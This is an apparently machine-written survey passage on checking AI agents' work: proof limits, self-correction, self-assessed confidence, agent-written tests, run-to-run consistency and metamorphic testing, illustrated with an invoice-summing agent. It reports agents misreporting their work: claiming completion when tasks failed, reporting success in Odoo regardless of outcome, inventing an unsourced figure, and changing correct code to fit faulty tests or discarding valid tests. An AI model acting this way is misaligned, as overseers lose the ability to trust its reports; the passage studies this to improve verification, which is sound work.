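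The guarantee is only that each test program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal test, when it runs as a single thread on a simplified model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. A library could meet it and still have bugs, such as sorting dates in the wrong order. Anthropic also found no proof for some programs, but that doesn't show that they have bugs.

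Bugs can also be in software that a proof relies on but doesn't cover. The programming blog kirancodes.me describes a file compression program that ten agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), on jmason.ie, quotes the result of testing the program 105 million times. The tests found no memory errors in the program itself, but they found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered, including a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.

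The most basic limit is that a proof can't show that the specification matches what people wanted. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification requires only that the result is at least zero. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, so the verifier accepts it, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

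Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced an existing method in which a model first writes its programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a set of simple coding tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs didn't state what the result should be, so the verifier had confirmed only properties such as that the program eventually stops. The method's instructions had called for test examples instead, which the verifier assumes to hold without proof. In the researchers' own system, every program came with a proof that referred to a separate specification, yet 11.5% of the programs in one collection and 14.8% in another still failed hidden tests. Some of those failures may come from faulty tests or from translating the programs into another language, rather than from wrong specifications.

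People also get specifications wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to help audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing programs with proofs. They found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. The mistakes can be tiny. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a similar benchmark, a model's specification required a number k to be smaller than the count of distinct elements in a list, which excluded valid inputs where k equals the count.

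Mathematicians face the same problem. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that in around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For one paper, on a question that had been open since 1960, the code's main theorem is one of the paper's corollaries. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, therefore distinguish proving a theorem already stated correctly in Lean from translating a whole text into Lean without changing its meaning. They consider the translation much harder, and Lean can't confirm that it is faithful.

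For the invoice agent, a specification might require the reported sum to equal the total of the net amounts on all 40 invoices. The agent could then prove that €52,000 meets this specification, and the department would still pay too little. A specification can also fail to require that the agent finish. Computer scientists call a program *partially correct* if every answer it returns is right, and *totally correct* if it also always returns an answer. An agent that tries to open the same file forever never returns a wrong sum, so it can be partially correct.

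### Missing and unused information

A check can miss an error because the information that would reveal it is missing from the record. It can also miss an error although the information is there, because the check doesn't use it. A more capable model can help only with unused information. This is how the six faults from the invoice example divide, assuming that the price list has no date and the request doesn't mention tax:

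| Fault | What the record holds | Information that would reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong addition | All 40 amounts and a sum that doesn't match them | Present |
| Skipped invoice | A list of 40 files, of which the agent opened 39 | Present |
| Invented figure | An error message and an amount with no source | Present |
| Endless loop | Many identical attempts to open one file | Present |
| Outdated price list | Last year's prices | Missing |
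| Misread request | A request that could mean net or gross | Missing |

Small details can determine whether a fault can be found from the record alone. If the price list has last year's date on it, or the request asks for the sum "including tax", the record contains what a check needs. If the harness doesn't save the list of files, the record won't show that the agent skipped one. A check can establish that the invented figure of €1,250 has no source, but it can't recover the true amount of €1,547, which is in the file that wouldn't open.

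Program code is a good place to look for unused information, since it largely determines what a program will do. In Anthropic's project, Claude found bugs in public libraries that had gone undetected for years. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports a similar case from its work on the software behind a blockchain. Claude missed a flaw in an ordinary code review, and the flaw emerged when the company tried to prove that the same code was correct, because a proof has to account for every step. Category Labs is not a neutral source, since it has invested heavily in proofs and chose the example.

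Wang and colleagues found that 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error, which suggests that agents leave a lot of information unused in their ordinary work. The remaining 28% are harder to interpret, because the information may have been missing or the model that annotated the runs may have failed to detect it.

If one check finds an error that another check missed on the same record, the record contained the information needed to find it. Showing that a record lacks this information is harder, because ten failed checks may all have missed the same clue. To prove it, someone has to describe a second situation that would have left exactly the same record but has a different right answer.

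### What counts as new information

If the information is missing from the record, someone or something has to add it. The agent could look up the current price on the supplier's website. It would find €2,261 in one scenario and €2,380 in the other, so the two records would then differ. For the ambiguous request, the agent could ask whether the department wants net or gross amounts, and a person's reply would supply the missing information. Checking a database can show whether a flight booking exists.

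An action adds useful information only if its result could differ between the situations that the check needs to tell apart. Reopening the old price list doesn't qualify, because it contains the same prices in both situations. The agent's statement that it has finished doesn't qualify either. Jarmak reports that one model submitted its work in all of its trials but had solved the task in only 44% of them, according to an external oracle. Jarmak therefore recommends requiring independently observed evidence, not just the agent's own report, before marking a task as complete.

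A second opinion on the same record adds nothing of this kind. If the second reviewer has only the record to go on, then

P(answer is wrong | record, second verdict) = P(answer is wrong | record).

The equation applies to an ideal reader who has extracted all the information in the record. Real checks miss some of it, so a second reviewer may catch an addition error that the first overlooked. But even a hundred reviewers can't tell from an undated list that the supplier has raised its prices, unless one of them knows something that isn't in the record, as a bookkeeper who has seen the new list would. Running the agent again and comparing the answers can also expose a slip, but it won't reveal the price change, because both runs use the same old prices.

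Agreement between reviewers can also look more impressive than it is, because graders that pass most answers will often agree by chance. In an example from Jarmak, two graders each pass 90 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 90 of the 100. If each had passed 90% independently, they would still have agreed on about 82.

The 10% risk is useful for deciding whether new information is worth its cost. Suppose that using an outdated list costs the department €119, the amount by which the reported sum is too low. At a 10% risk, the expected loss is €11.90, so a phone call to the supplier that costs €5 of somebody's time is worth making. At a 1% risk, the expected loss is €1.19 and the call isn't worth it. The call also helps only if the person who answers has the current prices. If they read from the same old list, both sources will agree and the sum will still be wrong.

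## Asking the agent to assess its own work

The simplest internal check is to ask the model whether its answer is right. Suppose the invoice agent fails to carry a digit and gets €60,880. Before the sum goes out, the harness can send it back to the same model and ask it to look for mistakes. The model writes a critique, then confirms or replaces the sum. The harness can also ask the model for the probability that the sum is right, and hold back any sum rated below, say, 90%.

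Researchers call the first procedure *intrinsic self-correction* if the model gives its second answer without new information, such as search results, a calculator's output or a hint about whether the first answer was right. This kind of review can find the lost carry, but not a price increase that the record doesn't mention. The model may also replace a right answer with a wrong one, a risk that doesn't arise when it only flags possible errors.

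### When revision raises accuracy

Suppose the first answer is right with probability p. Let f be the chance that the model spoils a right answer, d the chance that it spots a wrong one, and c the chance that it then repairs it. After one round of revision, the accuracy is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)dc.

The first term counts the right answers that survive revision, and the second counts the wrong ones that the agent repairs. With p = 0.8, d = 0.4 and c = 0.5, an agent that adds up 1,000 batches of invoices starts with 800 right sums and 200 wrong ones. It spots 80 of the wrong sums and repairs 40 of them. If f = 0.1, it also spoils 80 right sums, and its accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.76. If f = 0.02, it spoils only 16, and its accuracy rises to 0.824. In this example, revision breaks even at f = 0.05.

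In general, revision helps if

dc > f × p/(1 − p).

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition with a single correction rate in place of dc, and shows how quickly the condition becomes harder to meet as models improve. The factor p/(1 − p) is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. The second model can't gain from revision if it spoils more than 1/19 (about 5.3%) of its right answers, even if it corrects every wrong one. A revision step that helped an older agent can therefore harm a more accurate new one, unless the new agent also spoils a smaller share of its right answers.

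### What happened when models revised their answers

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, made many researchers sceptical of self-correction. As Reitich recounts, GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school maths problems at the first attempt but only 183 after one round of self-correction. The published totals show only that the model spoiled between 8 and 17 correct answers, depending on how many of its nine original errors it fixed.

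Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 revise only the answers they knew were wrong. It corrected four of its nine errors, raising the score to 195, and f was zero because it never revised a correct answer. A live agent can't use this procedure, because it requires ground truth, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty was in deciding which answers to change.

More recent results are mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 models with publicly available weights on three kinds of questions. Revising their own answers lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes/no questions about a text, for 10 of 28 on school maths, and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

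Two of Zhang's results show how much the starting accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, started with 17% of its maths answers right. It then corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 19% of its right ones to wrong, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B started with 89% of its answers right on the yes/no questions. It also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5% of its right ones to wrong, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

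The wording of the request also matters. Zhang tried five wordings with 11 models on the yes/no questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it least. Wordings that pressed harder for a change led the models to change more answers, and more of these extra changes were from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

A harness can revise only some answers. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict from the first answer whether a revision was worthwhile. For Qwen2.5-7B on yes/no questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder on questions about causes, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and using the classifier eliminated the entire gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory. Training the classifiers also required answers whose correctness was already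 known.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues studied which tasks benefit from self-correction. One task was SAT, in which the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Such an assignment can be very hard to find, but it can be checked by going through the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 74% of its wrong SAT answers and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, the same model corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

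Stav and colleagues found the same pattern within BBEH. They had two language models rate how easy it is to verify an answer in each group of problems, and self-correction tended to help more in the groups rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). We would expect this if a second look works by using information already in the record. An agent can use that information to check an invoice total, as it can with a SAT answer, but not to check the choice between net and gross.

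When there is no clear way to test an answer, a model may revise it without good reason. In the word game Codenames, where one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

### Spotting, locating and repairing

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separates three abilities that a successful revision might require: noticing that something is wrong, finding the faulty step and repairing it. Li collected the wrong answers that three older models gave to 500 school maths problems, then tested each model on its own errors.

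| Model | Wrong answers | Spotted | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with the model's own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 137 | 45 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 | 43 | 19 |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired 43 answers although it had called only 15 of them wrong. This is possible because Li made the two requests separately, and a model that is asked to revise may solve the problem again and get it right. Multiplying separately measured values of d and c would therefore underestimate this model's repairs. Measuring the product dc directly, as Reitich and Zhang do, is safer.

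GPT-3.5's 137 detections are hard to interpret because Li asked only about wrong answers and so couldn't measure false alarms. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how many right answers revision would have made wrong.

For the last column, the model wrote its own hints about which step to fix. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku made fewer repairs with these hints, perhaps because the hints pointed to the wrong step. DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight, which is too small a change to mean much.

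Li suggests that better models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and most of DeepSeek's other errors came from misunderstanding the problem or reasoning badly about it. The evidence is thin, because DeepSeek made only 30 errors and the models classified their own mistakes. The idea is still plausible, because an agent has a good chance of correcting an arithmetic slip on a second try but will probably misread a request the same way again.

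### Asking for a probability of success

An agent that can't repair its errors would still be useful if it could tell people which runs to distrust. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this in February on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, using GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One agent worked on each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success.

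The researchers asked the second agent for estimates at three stages. Before the work, it had only the task description and the project's code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it also had the record of the run so far. After the work, it had the finished patch. It could read and search files but couldn't run code, so it couldn't see test results. In a variant of the last stage, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

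| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

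After finishing the work, all three models predicted at least twice as many successes as the tests confirmed. Their estimates also hardly distinguished good patches from bad ones, which is a worse problem because subtracting a constant can't correct it. The models' AUROC scores were between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT ran from 0.46 to 0.70, so its result is consistent with chance.

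All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, despite having less information then, but the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that reading a plausible patch raises a model's estimate. In one task, an agent had to add a dark mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the estimated chance of success was 45%, with a comment that the exact name of a setting inside the browser engine might be hard to find. After the work, the patch looked sensible and the estimate rose to 82%, but the patch failed.

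The models' confidence mostly fell as they worked. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's dropped from 67% to 47%. These drops were a poor warning of failure, because the averages for successful and failed runs stayed within 5 percentage points of each other, and Claude's confidence fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded. Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work went on.

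### Why looking for bugs helped

Instructing the models to look for bugs lowered every model's average estimate and brought it closer to the truth. GPT's calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30, and Claude's from 0.37 to 0.24. A model can improve in this way by lowering its estimates for all patches or by lowering them for the bad patches in particular, but only the second helps anyone decide which patches to reject.

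GPT's calibration improved because its estimates fell overall, by 11 percentage points for patches that worked and 12 for patches that didn't. Its AUROC didn't improve, so it was no better at telling the two apart. A standard statistical correction of the original estimates did much better, with a calibration error of 0.01, but fitting it requires runs with known outcomes and so depends on an external test suite.

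Gemini and Claude seem to have become somewhat better at telling good patches from bad ones when they searched for bugs. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for bad patches and 5 for good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. In one task, a one-line patch added a field to a book search. An ordinary review put its chance of success at 85%. The search for bugs put it at 25%, after finding another part of the code that would still leave the field out of the results. The patch failed. However, neither model's overall difference between good and bad patches was statistically significant, and the search for bugs cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

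### How the broken tasks affect the result

Some of the confidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured may have been justified. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, and many of these have tests that reject correct patches.

Suppose 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and the tests wrongly rejected a good patch on all 30. The true success rates would then be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. The predictions of 73%, 77% and 61% would still be too high, though Claude's only slightly. The real correction must be smaller, because agents pass some broken tasks and because lenient tests accept some bad patches, which raises the measured success rate.

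Faulty verdicts also pull the AUROC towards 0.5, because they mix right patches into the group of failures. Suppose that a share α of the recorded failures were really successes, and that these received the same sort of estimates as other successes. Then

measured AUROC = (1 − α) × true AUROC + α × 0.5.

In the extreme case, 30 of GPT's 65 recorded failures were really successes. Then α would be about 0.46, and the measured AUROC of 0.58 would correspond to a true value of 0.65. The same calculation gives true values of 0.52 for Gemini and 0.58 for Claude. The broken tasks may have made the models look somewhat worse than they are, but the models' estimates would be weak guides even after this generous correction.

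### Newer models

More recently, *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which act through a robot or a simulated body. All eight were also generally overconfident, both about how much of the task they had completed and about whether they would finish it. Unlike in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, their assessments were more accurate after the task than before it. The results may differ because these agents could observe the effects of their actions, while the reviewing agents in the earlier study couldn't run the patches.

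More reasoning doesn't seem to stop agents from overrating their own work. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026), agents predicted their own scores and were too optimistic on average. Giving them more information reduced this optimism, but increasing their reasoning effort had almost no effect on it.

But not every newer model is overconfident. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) had six models match three short texts to their writers' ages. Without further context, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time, and its average confidence was 64%. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident: it was right 94% of the time, but its average confidence was 67%. For five of the six models, though, higher confidence went with either no more right answers or fewer. The study used only three texts, which Lee chose because they run against stereotypes about age, so it can't show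 how common these results are.

Other results are more favourable. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of asking agents for their confidence. All three gave estimates above the actual success rates, but the estimates were still useful for ranking runs. The study attributes the overestimates to a model's tendency to justify an action it has already chosen. A model may also have information about its chances of success that it doesn't state, and *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses a probe to look for this information in the model's internal states.

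### Finding errors in other people's work

While agents remained poor judges of their own work, models became very good at finding errors in documents. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured this improvement with CRED, a benchmark of errors in economics papers that evaluate government policies. The best models of February 2026 found about five in six of the planted errors, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about eighteen months earlier. In July, Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. The price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

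The age of the models can't fully explain Kaddour and colleagues' poor results, because they published in February, the same month that the best reviewers found five in six errors on CRED. The two tasks differ in several ways that make self-assessment harder.

An error planted in an otherwise complete paper often contradicts another part of the paper. For example, a number changed in the text may no longer match the table. CRED also gives the reviewing model a list of error types to look for. An agent reviewing its own patch has no such list, and the patch may be internally consistent but still not do what the user wanted.

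There is also a selection effect, because the errors left in an agent's own work are the ones the model missed while working, whereas planted errors aren't chosen to match the reviewer's blind spots. If a false belief about the task caused an error, the model probably still holds that belief when it reviews the result.

The 99% detection rate doesn't account for false findings, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott assess separately with an earlier model. It also comes from papers with one planted error each, and models found a smaller share of the errors when a paper contained several. Their confidence scores were too poorly calibrated to decide when a human could skip the review, and an agent needs this kind of judgment to decide whether to accept or revise its own answer.

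### Tests that the agent writes itself

A coding agent can run its work as well as reread it. It can write a test that feeds its program an input and compares the output with an expected result, then revise the program until the test passes. Running the program gives the agent new information about what the program actually does, but the expected result still comes from the agent.

Suppose the invoice agent writes a program to add up invoices and tests it on three made-up invoices with net amounts of €100, €200 and €300. If the program skips the last file, it prints €300 instead of the expected €600, and the test reveals the error. Now suppose the department wants amounts including 19% tax, but the agent has taken the request to mean net amounts. The correct total is €714, but the test passes because the program prints the €600 the agent expects.

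An agent that misreads a request can build the same misreading into both the program and its test. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this as a common-mode failure, in which two things fail together because they have the same origin. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misreading from the first agent's code, explanations or tests. Even then, two agents built on the same model may misread the request in the same way.

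Agents' tests are quite good at catching small mistakes. To measure this, researchers make small changes to a working program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and count how many make at least one test fail. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests caught 75% of the changes, Cursor's 65% and Codex's 55%, compared with 57% for tests by human developers. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that better models write fewer tests but aim them more precisely at the gaps.

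This method treats the original program as correct, so it can't show whether the tests check what the user asked for. Comparing those tests with independent ones can help show this. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages, and hidden tests checked each stage. Within comparable groups of stages, the hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time when the agent's own final test had passed, and 47.9% of the time when it had failed. The agents usually dismissed failures of their own tests.

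*FeatureArc* also found 239 stages where the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed but the hidden tests failed, which can happen when the agent's tests expect the wrong results. None of these stages had inherited a failure from the stage before. In 54.4% of them, the cause was wrong logic or a misread specification, and in another 24.3% it was a missed case or an incomplete feature.

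*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (November 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in recent models. Each model wrote test suites from the specification alone. The researchers ran these suites on a correct program written by a human and on incorrect programs for the same request.

| Model | Suites that failed a wrong program | Suites that passed the correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13% | 56% |
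| GPT-5.6 | 51% | 30% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | 84% | 42% |

A perfect suite would score 100% in both columns. GLM-5.2's suites caught most of the wrong programs, but more than half of the suites also rejected the correct one. Claude Fable 5's suites accepted the correct program most often, but they also accepted nearly all the wrong ones. The first column is uncertain because it can include only software projects where the model itself had written a wrong program. Fable 5 had only seven such projects, and its 95% interval runs from 1% to 29%. Those seven may also be unusually hard cases, in which a strong model misunderstood something and repeated the mistake in its tests.

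When a test fails, the agent has to decide whether the program or the test is wrong. *TDD-Agent* (2026) notes that an agent may change a correct program to satisfy a mistaken test. It may also discard a valid test to keep a faulty program. In most of the study's failures, the final program passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's tests.

Whether the model writes the code or the tests first may also matter. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) examines how a fault in the code can reappear in tests that the model writes afterwards, because the faulty code is then part of the model's input. Writing the tests first avoids this problem, but it doesn't help when the model misreads the request from the start. The test suites in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* were often wrong even though the models wrote them from the specification alone.

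### Whether writing tests leads to more solved tasks

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files on 83.6% of tasks and solved 74.4% of all tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on only 2.4% of tasks and solved almost as many, 71.8%. The test files contained far more statements that print a value for the model to read than statements that compare a value with an expected one.

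Comparing models can't show what the tests contribute, because the models differ in many other ways. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the instructions for four models and ran them on the same 500 tasks again. When they told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it did so on nearly every task and solved 359, the same number as before. It solved 27 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write tests, it solved 13 fewer tasks and read 49% less text.

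None of the four changes in the number of solved tasks was statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the agents' own tests are useless. The interval for Kimi includes a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points, and agents without their own test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out pieces of code directly.

### Business mistakes that produce no error message

Most of this evidence comes from programming, where the computer reports many mistakes automatically. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave coding agents 20 tasks in Odoo, a program companies use to manage orders, stock and staff. In one task, the agent had to fill two furniture orders on time and within budget while keeping a profit margin of at least 25%. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5, and a separate program compared the final database with the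 correct result.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on the easy tasks, but both models did worse as the number of constraints grew. The agents almost always reported success, whether the result was right or wrong. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback the agents received. When an agent misspelt a field name, it got an error message and could correct the mistake. Odoo gave no such message when an agent broke a company policy or bought from an unnecessarily expensive supplier. The agents may have assumed they had finished the job because their code ran without errors.

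In one run, the agent had to scrap circuit boards with water damage. It assumed without evidence that they were in a fridge and searched for a storage location of that name. The search ran without a fault but found nothing, so the agent concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away, although they were in the warehouse with all the others.

In another run, the policy was to order only from American suppliers. The agent wrote code that picked suppliers with words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst" in their names, although the database had a field for each supplier's country. The code ran, and it would have passed a test with suppliers called "American Steel" and "Tokyo Parts". Checking the chosen suppliers against the country field could have caught the mistake, even without a correct purchase order for comparison.

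## Comparing an agent's answers with one another

When an agent reviews its own sum of a batch of invoices, it often still relies on the assumption that caused the mistake. The harness can instead give the agent the same invoices again without showing it the first answer. If the first run reports €61,880 and the second €60,880, at least one sum is wrong, and this is clear even if nobody knows the right one. The same kind of comparison works with a slightly changed batch or a different model.

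### Repeating the task

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so two runs on the same batch can end differently. Suppose the harness runs the agent ten times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. A common measure of disagreement is the *entropy* of these groups,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers in each group and log is the natural logarithm. If seven runs report €61,880 and three report €60,880, then H = −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 ≈ 0.61 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different sums would give 2.30 nats. Ten runs that all lose the same carry and report €60,880 give 0, and so do ten correct runs.

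Researchers call this measure *semantic entropy* because it compares the meanings of answers, not their wording. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) and to Farquhar and colleagues (2024). Longer texts are harder to group by meaning than sums are. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) follows the 2024 procedure, in which a small language model checks whether two answers imply each other. If they do, they go into the same group.

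Disagreement between runs predicts an agent's errors moderately well. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents built on four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required looking up several documents. Disagreement predicted wrong answers with an AUROC ranging from 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. In a smaller comparison with three of the models, the AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.74 for disagreement and between 0.48 and 0.55 for the agents' stated confidence.

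Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, mostly found the opposite. Their agents searched the web for obscure facts or answered expert-level exam questions, with eight runs per task. For the two models whose runs they compared, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84 on the web searches, while the confidence an agent stated at the end of a single run had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.92. Semantic entropy did better on the exam questions. Stated confidence may do better on the web searches because an agent that finds a page matching every clue has good reason to be sure.

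In Mehta's tests, disagreement between runs was more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer than for choosing which answer to give. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy on the accepted answers from 74–82% to 87–88% for three of the four models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained only about 1 point.

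### Errors that come back

Suppose the invoice agent gets 100 of 1,000 batches wrong, and a second run repeats the same wrong sum in 60 of those 100. Comparing the two runs then exposes at most 40 of the errors, because the other 60 look the same as batches where both runs are right.

The second run also makes new mistakes. If it too gets 100 batches wrong, and either repeats the first run's error or gives the right answer on each batch the first run got wrong, then it is wrong on 40 batches that the first run got right. The department receives 80 alarms, half of them for first answers that were correct. Among the 920 sums it accepts, the error rate is 6.5%, down from 10%.

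Comparing an agent's answers across runs catches errors that change from run to run but misses those that stay the same. If 60% of errors return in a second run, the value of more runs depends on whether the same errors return each time. An error that has probability r of returning in each new run will be missed after k new runs with probability r^k. If r is 0.6 for every error, the comparison misses about 22% of errors after three new runs and about 1% after nine. But if 60% of the errors always return and the rest never do, it misses 60% regardless of the number of runs.

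Many real errors recur when a model is run again. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers that models gave with high confidence. In models given the final training that turns them into assistants, 68.4% of these errors came back as the same invented answer in ten new samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on models without this training and 0.51 on models with it. In Mehta's tests, 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's were on tasks where the agent followed at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs. Some of these weren't real errors, because the grading program rejected answers such as "Pasek and Paul" when it expected "Pasek & Paul".

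Reasoning before answering seems to make a model's remaining errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the model Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, including from 30% to 49% for the larger model on one set of maths problems. The models made far fewer errors when they reasoned, but agreement between their answers is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a difficult science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the questions were multiple choice, which makes wrong answers more likely to match.

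*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that a true agreement rate above 50% guarantees that the most common answer is right, provided that no single wrong answer ever makes up more than half of a model's wrong answers. In the study's data, on questions where the most common answer was wrong, that answer typically made up 67% to 75% of all wrong answers, so the threshold would have to be well above 50%. If all wrong answers are the same, no threshold works. Finding the right threshold also requires an external test suite, because it takes questions with known answers.

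A misread request is especially likely to produce a stable error. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) asked models about terms with a special local meaning, without defining them. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, disagreement over ten samples had an AUROC of only 0.62, which fell to 0.56 when the terms were common words with a new definition. Similarly, an agent that takes "how much we owe" to mean the net amount will probably do so in every run.

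### Changing the task in a known way

Changing the input reveals some stable errors. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed this method, *metamorphic testing*, in 1998. People who don't know the right output may still know how a change in the input should affect it. A rule that states the expected effect is called a *metamorphic relation*.

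The sine function gives a simple example, because sin(π − x) = sin x for every x. Suppose a program should compute the sine of angles in radians but treats them as degrees. For x = 1 it returns 0.0175, and for π − 1 it returns 0.0374. The two results should be equal, so the tester can tell that the program is wrong without knowing that the sine of 1 is 0.8415. Passing the test proves little, however, because a program that always returns 0 would also pass.

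*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) writes a relation as R_i ⇒ R_o, where R_i connects the inputs and R_o the outputs. The check reports a fault when R_i holds but R_o doesn't. Here are some relations for the invoice agent:

| Change to the batch | Expected effect on the sum | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the invoices | None | The agent always skips the last file |
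| Remove an invoice for €1,190 | Falls by €1,190 | The agent never counted that invoice |
| Split the batch in two | The two sums add up to the old one | The agent adds long lists wrongly |
| Raise the tax from 19% to 20% on every invoice | Rises by about 0.84% | The agent adds up net amounts |

The tax relation can expose the misread request, which ten identical runs would probably miss. It works because whoever wrote it knew that the department wanted the tax included, so it adds information missing from the record. None of the four relations exposes the outdated price list, because a sum based on last year's prices satisfies them all.

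A tester can use the same relation to check any number of batches without an answer key, but the change to the input must have the expected effect. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change the label, but if the synonym is less flattering than the original word, a changed label may be correct, and the test then raises a false alarm. Random variation between runs can also violate a relation, so a tester may have to run both versions of the input several times.

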